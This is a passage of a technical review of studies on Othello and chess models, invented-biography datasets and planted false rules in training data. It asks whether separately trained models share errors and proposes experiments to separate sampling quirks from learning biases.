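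Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that the style of the data matters a great deal. They trained models on directions for journeys through Manhattan. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the length of each street. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the model's least likely legal turn, the first model completed 66% of its journeys without an invalid turn. The second completed 64%, despite having ten times as much data and a much larger network. A model trained on 91 million random walks completed nearly all of its journeys. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity's datasets allow a cleaner comparison because the expert and random sets contain 500,000 games each.

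### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Even models trained on random games may agree on something less detailed than the full board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five architectures on the same 20 million Othello games: a transformer, an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network (RNN) and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that, like the recurrent networks, keeps a running summary of the sequence. Every model's most probable move was legal at least 99.2% of the time.

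Vafa and colleagues then tested how each model generalises from a small amount of new data, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences. Because the labels are random, the model's predictions for other sequences show which ones it treats as similar. If it relies on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

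The models fell well short of this ideal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, but a transformer that had never trained on Othello also scored 0.70. For distinguishing different boards, all five architectures scored lower after training on Othello than before.

The confusion was greatest between different boards with the same legal next moves. The table shows how well the trained models distinguished pairs of different boards:

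| Architecture | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained the models further to predict the full board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This can happen because changing the colour of one disc doesn't always change which moves are legal next.

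The training task offers a plausible explanation. If a program picks uniformly among the legal moves, two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct prediction for the next move, so telling them apart doesn't improve it. The difference may matter a few moves later, but a transformer can work it out then because the earlier moves are still in its input.

Changing the architecture doesn't remove this cause of agreement, because all five models had the same task. Changing the generator might, because experts often choose different moves on two boards with the same legal moves, so distinguishing the boards is more useful for predicting their games. Li and colleagues found a hint of this when they measured how strongly each square affected a model's top predicted move. In the random-trained model, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while many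 other squares also mattered in the championship-trained model.

The models may still contain information about the full board. When Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer further to predict which player had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without earlier Othello training. A probe can also be very accurate on individual squares and still often make a mistake somewhere on the board. If it is right about each square 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 77% of the time. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of their model than the correct board.

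The evidence for grouping by legal moves also has weaknesses. The test sequences were openings of at most ten moves, all leading towards a single board. Boards with the same legal moves may have more similar histories than other boards, in which case even an untrained network might confuse them more often. Vafa and colleagues report this breakdown only for trained models, so the size of that effect is unknown.

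Still, two models that group boards by legal moves could get a high alignment score even if neither fully represents the position. To check, a researcher could measure alignment separately on sets of boards that have the same legal moves but different discs. If the models align well across the whole game but poorly within these sets, they mostly share a representation of which moves are legal next.

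### Disjoint sets of random games

None of these studies trained models on disjoint sets of random games and compared their errors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that training on random legal moves teaches a model to give all legal moves equal probability. To make the correct probability exactly 1/k for each of k legal moves, the experimenter should generate new games by picking uniformly among the legal moves at every turn, instead of reusing Li and colleagues' games.

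Uniform play also makes the results easier to interpret. A standard based only on the rules would also give each of the k legal moves a probability of 1/k. Because the generator and the rules set the same target, generator artefacts don't affect the comparison. Any deviation from 1/k that the models share must come from the sample, a learning bias or chance.

Good Othello models still deviate enough from uniform play for this to work. Chawla and colleagues scored their models with the formula

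α = 1 − KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖U)

where P is the true distribution, Q is the model's and U gives all 65 possible outputs (64 squares and a pass) the same probability. Their model of standard Othello scored 0.995. In a position with ten legal moves, that score leaves a KL divergence of about 0.009. If the model gave no probability to illegal moves, its probabilities for the legal ones would typically be about 0.014 above or below the correct 0.10.

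A second kind of deviation is the probability a model gives to illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total for Li and colleagues' random-trained model. It stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58, even though the model's most probable move is almost always legal. The paper also separated illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. If two models both give too much probability to the last kind, they may have the same trouble tracking whose turn it is.

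The experiment would need several disjoint samples of random games and at least two models trained on each sample. For each new position, the experimenter would subtract the true probability of each move from the probability the model gives it. The true probability is 1/k for each of the k legal moves and 0 for any illegal move. Comparing these deviations between models trained on the same sample and models trained on different samples would distinguish sampling quirks from learning biases. Repeating the experiment with LSTMs or Mamba models would show whether a bias is specific to transformers.

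Direct sampling quirks should be easiest to find partway through the opening. If a sequence with ten legal continuations occurs 100 times in training, the frequency of each continuation typically differs from the expected 10% by about 3 percentage points by chance. Sequences of only the first few moves occur too often for chance to produce such large differences, and most test sequences from late in the game never appear in training.

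Chawla and colleagues have released their game engine, training data and models, which the experimenter could reuse. Training on dozens of separate samples would take much less compute if each contained 20,000 games, the size Yuan and Søgaard used for alignment. Models trained on so few games also predict enough illegal moves for the experimenter to count how often two models choose the same one.

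## Chess: telling illegal moves from bad ones

Games by good chess players contain almost no terrible legal moves, such as giving away the queen for nothing, and no illegal ones, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn. Two models trained on these games can therefore reject the same moves because both have learned the players' habits, and this can look like agreement on the rules.

The championship-trained Othello model had the same problem, but chess has more rules that can be confused with habits. Each of the six kinds of piece moves differently, and even a normal move for a piece is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack.

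In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) describe a chess model that learned which replies to check are good much better than which are legal. The training data was complete games, but they left replies to check out of the training loss, so the model was never trained to predict them. When its king was in check, the model gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Yet when several replies were legal, the one it ranked highest among them was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

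Marosi and Antal also trained models on games in which no check ever occurs. They tested these models on pairs of positions with check, using the same two moves for both positions. One move was legal only in the first position, and the other only in the second. The models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 to 78% of pairs, compared with 93 to 97% for fully trained models. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and score zero. The models trained without check probably succeeded because players in their training games still never moved a king onto an attacked square. Two such models could agree on a correct reply to check without any example of one in their training data.

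### Earlier chess models

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on 200,000 games. They gave it the start of a game and the square of one piece, then checked where it moved that piece. The destination was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece the player moved next, but 91.9% for other movable pieces. For pieces with several legal destinations, they took that many of the model's top choices, and about 85% were legal. They attribute this to training on real games, which emphasise "meaningful" moves.

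In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on 16 million human games, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. The model won 70% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 17% when games began with 20 random moves. A probe for the players' strength classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, and adding a "high skill" direction to the model's activations raised the win rate in these games to 43%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the model imitating weak players.

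### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with the GPT-2 architecture, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three are curated and contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games that Stockfish played as White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

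One objective is ordinary next-token prediction, which trains the model to predict the move somebody played. The distribution objective instead trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all squares with a movable piece, then over all squares the chosen piece can reach. It therefore doesn't penalize a legal move for being bad. The other two objectives each combine one of these with a board probe trained jointly with the model.

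On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest random dataset, the Stockfish games and the Lichess games made 99.75 to 99.98% legal moves. To test whether they were sound, Balogh and Jelasity had each one play Black against an opponent that makes only legal moves:

1. The game starts with ten moves from the model's training data.
2. For each legal move available to White, the opponent finds the illegal reply that the model would consider most likely. It plays the move for which this reply has the highest probability.
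3. The model plays its most probable reply. The trial counts as a failure if the reply is illegal or if the model declares the game over too early. Otherwise the game continues.

They repeated this from 1,000 openings and also tried four simpler opponents. The table shows how often two of the next-token models failed:

| How White chooses its legal moves | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess model after 60 random moves |
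|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The model's most likely move | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| The model's least likely move | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| To make the board probe as wrong as possible | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

In ordinary games, 99.86% of one model's moves and 99.85% of the other's were legal, but the strongest opponent got one model to play illegal moves far more often than the other.

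The 97% figure includes two kinds of error. The random-trained model made an illegal move in 44.5% of trials and wrongly declared the game over in 50.2%. Both break the rules, but a model that can't identify when a game has ended may still have learned how the pieces move.

In the Lichess data, 70% of games end early, mostly because a player resigns, runs out of time or agrees to a draw. When White played the moves the Lichess model ranked highest, the model ended the game too early in 21% of trials and made an illegal move in only 3%. Stopping where a person would resign is an artefact of how the data was generated, so models trained on separate samples of Lichess games would probably share it.

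Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess model looked sound because it steers games towards familiar positions. Playing well probably also helped it look sound. Against random moves, it failed in just 11% of games, but the games lasted only about 50 more moves on average. Most must therefore have ended legally, presumably in checkmate, before the model had many chances to make a mistake.

Random openings removed much of this protection. After 20, 40 and 60 random moves, the strongest opponent got the Lichess model to play an illegal move in 67, 79 and 86% of trials, respectively. Two Lichess models that agree after ordinary openings may therefore share a version of the rules that works mainly in positions people tend to reach.

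The Othello model trained on random games also had far more data, so the Othello results can't separate the effect of playing style from that of dataset size. The two chess datasets of 500,000 games, one random and one from Millionbase, help to separate them. The next-token models trained on these datasets each made legal moves about 96% of the time on test games of the kind they were trained on. Against random moves, the random-trained model made an illegal move in 61% of trials and the Millionbase model in 72%. Against a variant of the strongest opponent, both made an illegal move in every trial. At equal size, the style of play made much less difference than the Othello comparison suggests, although starting each model from openings in its own style probably favoured the Millionbase model.

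### A shared failure after move 150

With the distribution objective, random moves made the Lichess model fail in 91% of trials instead of 11%, but illegal moves and early endings account for only 17 of those 91 percentage points. Most of the other failures probably happened after move 150 (counting both players' moves), where the models suddenly become unreliable.

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence. Because all six datasets exclude games longer than 150 moves, training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the longest game. The distribution objective doesn't train models to win, so their games often last long enough to reach those places.

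This failure would persist with a different sample, or even with human games instead of random ones, because every dataset went through the same filter. It also depends on the architecture. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture and found a similar bias towards 150 moves, but some of these models could still make legal moves beyond that point. The researchers suspect this is because LLaMA represents positions in the sequence differently.

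The strongest opponent made the LLaMA next-token models fail in 98% of trials when they were trained on the largest random dataset, and in 66% when they were trained on Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the errors are not specific to one architecture. Failure rates can't fully establish this, though, because two models can each fail in 98% of trials on different sequences.

### Whether the model uses the board that a probe reads

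If a model chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should make the model play illegal moves. One of Balogh and Jelasity's opponents tries to confuse the probe. It made the probe less accurate, but it led the random-trained model to play an illegal move less often than random moves did (54% compared with 67%).

If a model plays an illegal move because it acts on a mistaken board, the move should be legal on that board. But in the models trained on the three large datasets, only 2 to 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked were legal on the board the probe decoded. (The paper's main text describes these figures the other way round, but its conclusion fits only this reading.) Training the probe jointly with the model made the probe almost perfectly accurate but barely reduced the model's failures. The changes in the activations that would most affect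 the probe's answer were also almost perpendicular to those that would most affect the model's next move.

These results concern the last layer, where Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes. Karvonen found that the model's internal board clearly affects its moves earlier in the network. Karvonen removed a piece from that board by subtracting the probe's direction for the piece, then checked whether the model's next moves were legal with the piece gone. In a 16-layer model, editing several layers raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92%. In an 8-layer model, the share was 86% after editing only the fifth layer and 43% after editing only the last, about the same as with no edit.

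By the last layer, the model has probably already used its representation of the board to choose a move. To test whether two models make the same illegal move because they share a mistaken representation, an experimenter should therefore probe the middle layers, then edit the representations the probes find to confirm that both models use them.

### What ordinary test games can hide

Suppose two models each make 99.85% legal moves on the same test games. Both move legally 99.70% of the time if they never make mistakes in the same positions, and 99.85% of the time if they always do. Their overall agreement on legality therefore depends very little on whether their mistakes coincide.

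Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found that models with nearly the same accuracy on human games can differ considerably on random ones. They trained four architectures on 10 million human games to report the exact state after every move, including castling rights and move counters. The largest versions got 99.95 to 99.99% of the states in human games right. Their accuracy was 96.6 to 99.0% on random games cut to the same lengths as human games, and 61% to about 80% on full-length random games. The Gated DeltaNet model was second-best on the shortened games and worst on the full-length ones.

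Some errors may depend on the style of play in the training games. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, models trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, while next-token models trained on the large curated datasets had the most trouble with pawn moves.

### Do the failures transfer?

The natural next experiment is to test whether sequences that break one model also break others. Balogh and Jelasity don't report this comparison. The idea goes back at least to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which found that many images altered to fool one network also fool networks trained on disjoint data.

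Different programs that play the board game Go can also lose to the same strategy. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a strategy that beat the program KataGo in 97% of games also works against a program with a different architecture, a vision transformer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a player developed against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without retraining. Even these low rates are notable because the best human players almost never beat such programs. However, lost games may have different causes from illegal moves.

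The experimenter would train at least two models on each of several disjoint samples of random chess games, as in the proposed Othello experiment, and two more on an equally large sample of human games. The strongest opponent would then attack one of the models trained on random games, starting from openings absent from all the samples. The experimenter would save each sequence that ends in an illegal reply well before move 150 and set early endings aside.

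The other models would receive the same sequences. If the opponent instead played a new game against each model, it would find each model's own weak spots, and the failure rates would not show whether the models share any. The experimenter would record how often each model replies with an illegal move and how often the models make the same illegal move. The comparison also needs each model's control rate of illegal moves, measured on ordinary random positions at the same stage of the game.

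Suppose 60% of the sequences also break a second model trained on the same sample, 45% break models trained on disjoint random samples, and the control rate is 2% for every model. Sharing a sample would then account for about 15 percentage points. The other 43 points above the control rate would come from a learning bias or from something common to all random games, such as a type of position they rarely contain. Training models with another architecture on the same samples would help distinguish these two explanations.

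Results for the human-trained models are harder to interpret because random positions are unlike the games in their training data. If their control rate is already 20%, a transfer rate of 25% is weak evidence of a shared failure. Repeating the experiment in the other direction, with sequences that break a human-trained model, would help. In either direction, the rates come from positions chosen because one model fails there, so they don't estimate how often two models share errors in ordinary games.

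Some of this is possible with existing models. Balogh and Jelasity (2026, *chess-models*) have released all 48 models, one for each combination of dataset, objective and architecture. Anyone could take sequences that break the GPT-2 model trained on 10 million random games and try them on the LLaMA model trained on the same games, or on the Lichess model. But no two models in the collection differ only in their seeds, and it has no two random samples of the same size.

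Filling those gaps would take fairly little compute. The shortest of Balogh and Jelasity's training runs took 70 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, training two models on each of ten samples of 500,000 games would take about 23 hours. The strongest opponent needed about 8 seconds per game against a model of this kind, so 1,000 games would take a little over two hours.

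## Invented biographies and planted false rules

A chess model that has learned the rules can find legal moves in positions that never appeared in its training games. A model trained on invented biographies cannot work out facts about a new person this way, because the facts are arbitrary. If two such models agree on the birthplace of a person missing from their training data, the reason must be how common each city is overall, a sampling quirk, a learning bias or chance.

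### People invented by a program

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created the biographies that later studies adapted. Their program invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. It drew most attributes independently, with every value equally likely. It then wrote six sentences about each person, choosing each one's wording from about 50 templates.

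City of work is the exception, because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. A model that has learned a person's employer can infer the city, and a model that has learned nothing about the person can often be right by guessing New York, where many of the companies are based. An experimenter studying shared errors should draw this attribute independently too.

When each person had only one biography, models could memorise the text without being able to answer questions about it. After Allen-Zhu and Li trained such models further on questions about half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half could be close to zero. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order.

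Two models with this problem would both have to guess at facts they had memorised, and a researcher could mistake their errors for missing knowledge. Varied wording is easy to produce. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, uses 50 templates for each of six attributes and puts the sentences in any order. That gives 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, possible biographies per person.

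### A favourite city that arises by chance

A calculation for a hypothetical dataset shows how easily two models could agree on a quirk. Suppose a program gives each of 10,000 people a birthplace picked at random from 200 equally likely cities. The expected count per city is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 cities, the most common birthplace, say Lima, will typically have about 70 people, almost three standard deviations above the average.

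A model that has learned these frequencies but no facts about a particular person gives Lima a probability of 0.7% and the average city 0.5%. If models that fit this sample always give their most probable answer, they will all name Lima for every such person. They will always agree, but they will be right about only one new person in 200. In a fresh sample of 10,000 people, a different city would almost certainly be the most common.

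The agreement depends on the models always choosing their top answer. If they drew answers at random from their probabilities, they would match 0.51% of the time, compared with 0.50% if all the cities were equally common. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because even with a million people one city would still lead, though it would be only about 4% above average instead of 40%.

Here the generator is the program that invents people, so the table of 10,000 people is part of the sample. If two models train on differently worded biographies of the same people, Lima will be the most common city in both training sets. Disjoint samples therefore need different people as well as different wording.

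Real networks don't fit frequencies perfectly. The leading city will typically be only two or three people ahead of the next, so small differences between seeds could change the top answer. It's safer to compare the models' probabilities for all 200 cities by correlating their deviations from 0.5%.

### When models learn individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how knowledge of invented people develops during training. Their standard experiment used 64,000 people and a transformer with 44 million parameters. Each person had six independently drawn attributes, including a birthplace from a list of 800 cities. For each person, the researchers used 20 of each attribute's 25 sentence templates in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence from training.

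They compared each model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss possible using only how common each attribute value is. For an attribute with n equally likely values, this baseline is ln n, which is 5.3 for 200 universities and 6.7 for 800 cities. A model with a lower loss on the people in its training data has learned something about them individually.

The loss fell quickly to the baseline, plateaued there, and then fell again as the models learned individual facts. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the models learned to attend to a person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

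On the plateau, a model is close to the state assumed in the Lima calculation. If an experimenter stops training two models after the same number of steps, both may have learned only the frequencies, especially if the population is large. Their agreement would then be little evidence of what they would have in common after learning the facts. The experimenter should check that each model's loss has fallen well below the baseline before comparing them.

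Zucchet and colleagues also made some people more common than others. The probability of choosing person i for a biography was proportional to i^(−α), so everyone was equally likely at α = 0, and larger values made the people at the top of the list more common. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Uneven frequencies help early in training but hurt later, because models learn slowly about people who rarely appear.

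Uneven frequencies could also make models much more likely to make the same guess. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person would account for about 1.1% of all biographies. That person's birthplace would therefore appear at least nine times as often as the average city. Two models that had learned only how often each city appears would both clearly favour that birthplace, even if they were trained on different biographies of the same population.

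The researchers then tested the models on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline because the models had started to make confident wrong guesses. A well-calibrated model would have stayed at the baseline. The models were still less confident about these people than about the ones they had learned.

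Zucchet and colleagues didn't check whether models trained with different seeds made the same guesses. They also leave open which people in the training data influence a guess about somebody new, though it may be people with similar names. The program drew surnames from a list of 1,000, so each surname belongs to about 64 of the 64,000 people. If a model guesses from people who share the new person's surname, two models trained on the same population could easily make the same guesses, while a model trained on other people would have different namesakes to draw on. If the guesses depend on random differences between training runs, even models trained on the same population would disagree.

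To find out, an experimenter could ask several models about the same unseen names. With 800 equally likely cities, unrelated guesses would match about once in 800 questions. The experimenter should train each model from scratch rather than fine-tune copies of one model. The copies would share starting weights, and Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what a model knew about the people it had learned earlier.

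### Surnames that predict the answer

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a link between surnames and attributes that models could apply to new people. They invented 20,000 people and assigned each surname a value for an attribute, such as a specific birthplace. Each person received their surname's value with probability ρ and a randomly chosen value otherwise.

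As ρ increased, models asked about people who didn't exist became more likely to give the answer assigned to the surname. The models were so confident in these answers that methods for detecting made-up answers worked much worse at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. This training became less effective as ρ increased, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

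Guessing from the surname is sensible in this world. Suppose there are 200 cities and ρ = 0.9. Two models that always follow the surname will agree on every question. They will answer correctly for about 90% of new people and give the same wrong answer for the rest.

Models trained on disjoint samples can still share errors if the same surname rule applies to both samples. The rule is then a generator artefact, at least when the question is where a particular person was born. It differs from the false employers proposed earlier as planted quirks because each false employer concerns one person, while a surname rule also affects guesses about people who are not in the data. An experimenter could trace the rule's effect by assigning different cities to the surnames in each sample. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with one another, so they don't report how often the models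 shared errors.

### Correct answers against false rules

All the biographies so far are true in their own world, but natural text also contains false statements, often alongside true ones about the same thing. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested which of two contradictory answers a model prefers when both are equally common.

Krestnikov's main training files contain 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version, the mistakes are random. For example, one solution simplifies 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the incorrect solutions apply a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent.

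The choice of measure matters a great deal here. Suppose a problem has 12 equally common wrong answers. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer then beats any single wrong one, although the model has no preference for correct answers over wrong ones as a group. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that the program could have produced:

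share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

A model that only matches the frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The table shows averages over four seeds. The pairwise column gives the percentage of problems on which the model preferred the correct answer to the one random error in the file.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share, equal-length answers |
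|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the models modestly preferred the correct answer to random errors. Problems from a different generator gave almost the same result, 59.4%. The pairwise figure of 87.4% greatly overstates this preference.

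The low shares in the smaller models don't necessarily mean that they favored false answers, because small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training. In a related arithmetic test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on data without errors gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter model.

When the errors were coherent, models of every size had roughly no preference between the correct and false answers. They favored the correct answer on slightly under 50% of problems, mainly because the false answers were on average 0.58 characters shorter, and shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities. On problems where both answers had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov had earlier interpreted the low shares as a preference for simpler false rules, but withdrew that claim.

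These results also show a trace of a sampling quirk, because the models had apparently memorised many of the particular errors in their training data. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer had 59.0% of the probability when compared with all possible errors, but 77.6% when compared with only the random error in the file. These averages imply that the error in the file received roughly 17% of the probability, while each of the other 11 or so errors received about 2%.

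Suppose two models choose their answers in proportion to these probabilities, and every possible error is equally likely to appear in a file. When both are wrong, their answers would match about 20% of the time if they trained on the same file, and about 8% of the time if they trained on files with newly drawn errors. These are rough estimates, but Krestnikov's design could measure the difference directly.

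A coherent false rule would survive the same change of file. It also doesn't need to be much more common than the truth for models to prefer it. In a version where each problem appeared only once, Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the coherent false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

### Predictable errors and the limits of compression

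Krestnikov's original explanation was that models favour whichever system of answers is easier to compress. A correct rule summarises many solutions, while a model has to store random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as compact as the correct one, so models should show no preference between them.

If compression explained why models prefer the truth, they should prefer it more strongly when the false rule takes more information to store. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that add a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. As the table grew from 1 to 64 numbers, the correct share for models with 86 million parameters fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In another test, mixing two false rules instead of using one raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov concludes that compression motivated the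 experiments but that they do not demonstrate it as a mechanism.

The 55.6% result is also an exception to the main finding, because a one-number table is a single consistent rule. For the smallest models, the correct answer's share was even higher, at 62.6%. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why the models still favored the correct answer.

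Larger models showed the same contrast between random and coherent errors. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. They were correct 54.5 to 56.8% of the time when the errors were random and 49.3 to 50.7% of the time when the errors were coherent.

A third kind of error used a table of ten numbers, and one visible digit in the problem determined which number to add. These errors look varied, but a model can learn to predict them. The correct share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. This drop may only mean that the models were less confident about the correct answer, not that they preferred the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the false answer selected by the digit.

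Krestnikov also tested coherent errors in Wikipedia text by replacing every mention of one name with another, such as France with Japan. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs. So the lack of preference isn't limited to mathematics, though this experiment used only the pairwise measure and didn't control well for length.

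### Sources that make the same mistakes

In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing identifies who wrote each solution. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied text from simulated experts who each know part of a fictional world. They kept the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the names with invented ones and gave each expert a mixture of correct and false beliefs. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts.

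With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This works because the experts' errors are independent. If their wrong answers to a question are spread evenly over 40 alternatives, about 20 experts give the correct answer and only about two give each wrong one. A model that chooses its most probable answer therefore tends to choose the one that more experts gave than any other. When the model drew answers at random from its probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

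*Transcendence* (2024) reports a similar effect in chess and in a small mathematical model, where low randomness and a diverse set of experts allowed the trained model to beat the experts it learned from. The preference for the most probable answer that made every model name Lima can therefore also make models agree on the truth, depending on why that answer is the most common.

Voting doesn't help if most experts share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that models can still do well if experts write mostly about subjects they understand, because the correct answer then appears more often than the misconception. With enough experts writing mainly within their specialities, the models were nearly perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

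An experimenter testing for shared errors should draw new experts as well as new paragraphs for each model, because two models trained on different paragraphs by the same five experts could both learn those experts' mistakes.

Models can also learn which sources tend to agree with each other. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on equations written by several simulated agents, each equation preceded by its agent's label. Every operator had two possible meanings, so 3 op 2 might equal 5 under one and 1 under the other. The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true.

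In one version, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others used it at most 20% of the time. The training data showed a new agent using only three operators, and the researchers asked the model how that agent would use a fourth. The model generally predicted the true answer if the agent had been truthful on the first three, and the opposite if it had been untruthful.

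This pattern disappeared when each of the original agents was instead truthful about different operators. The model even predicted false answers for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

Since the choice of true meanings was arbitrary, the model could not tell from the arithmetic which agents were right. It could learn only that some agents behaved alike. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of agent the equation came from. Two models could therefore contain the same information and still give different answers if they associated the question with different agents.

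*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a one-layer transformer. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. Here too, the separation helped it predict what came next because true statements in the data tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones.

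### When agreement follows consistency

Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If wrong answers are spread evenly over 12 possibilities, both models are right on 25% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 2%, so when they agree, they are right 92% of the time.

If a false rule produces the same wrong answer every time, the models are still both right on 25% of the questions, but they also give the same wrong answer on 25%, so when they agree, they are right only half of the time. The models are as accurate as before, but their agreement is no longer evidence that an answer is correct.

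Agreement between models can even be evidence against the answer they share. In Krestnikov's experiment with 60% false solutions, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. If two such models chose independently, they would agree on about 60% of problems, and 87% of their shared answers would be wrong. Fresh samples of training data wouldn't change this, because they would all contain the false rule.

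A consistent false rule may be easier to reject if it conflicts with other training data. Krestnikov added tasks that checked the false solutions against results from other areas of mathematics. The smallest models then preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. Krestnikov measured only pairwise accuracy here, so part of the increase could come from the models spreading probability over more wrong answers.

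None of these studies measured how often separately trained models gave the same false answer. An experimenter could do so by using Krestnikov's published generator to make several files of problems. In half of the files, the false solutions would follow the rule a(b + c) = ab + c, and in the other half, a(b + c) = b + ac. The experimenter would train at least two models on each file and test them all on new problems where both false answers have the same length, such as 2(3x + 4), which becomes 6x + 4 under the first rule and 3x + 8 under the second.

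If each model's errors follow the false rule in its own file, that rule is responsible. If models trained on either kind of file tend to answer ab + c, they probably share a learning bias towards multiplying only the first term. A few files with random errors would show whether models make this mistake even without a consistent false rule to learn from.

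## Probabilistic grammars: models trained on disjoint samples

The Othello, chess and biography studies didn't compare the errors of models trained on disjoint samples from one generator. Favero and colleagues trained two models this way on a random grammar and found that they stayed close until they began to memorise their own training sets. Because the grammar's structure is known, we can also work out that the models agreed on only part of it.

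### The Random Hierarchy Model

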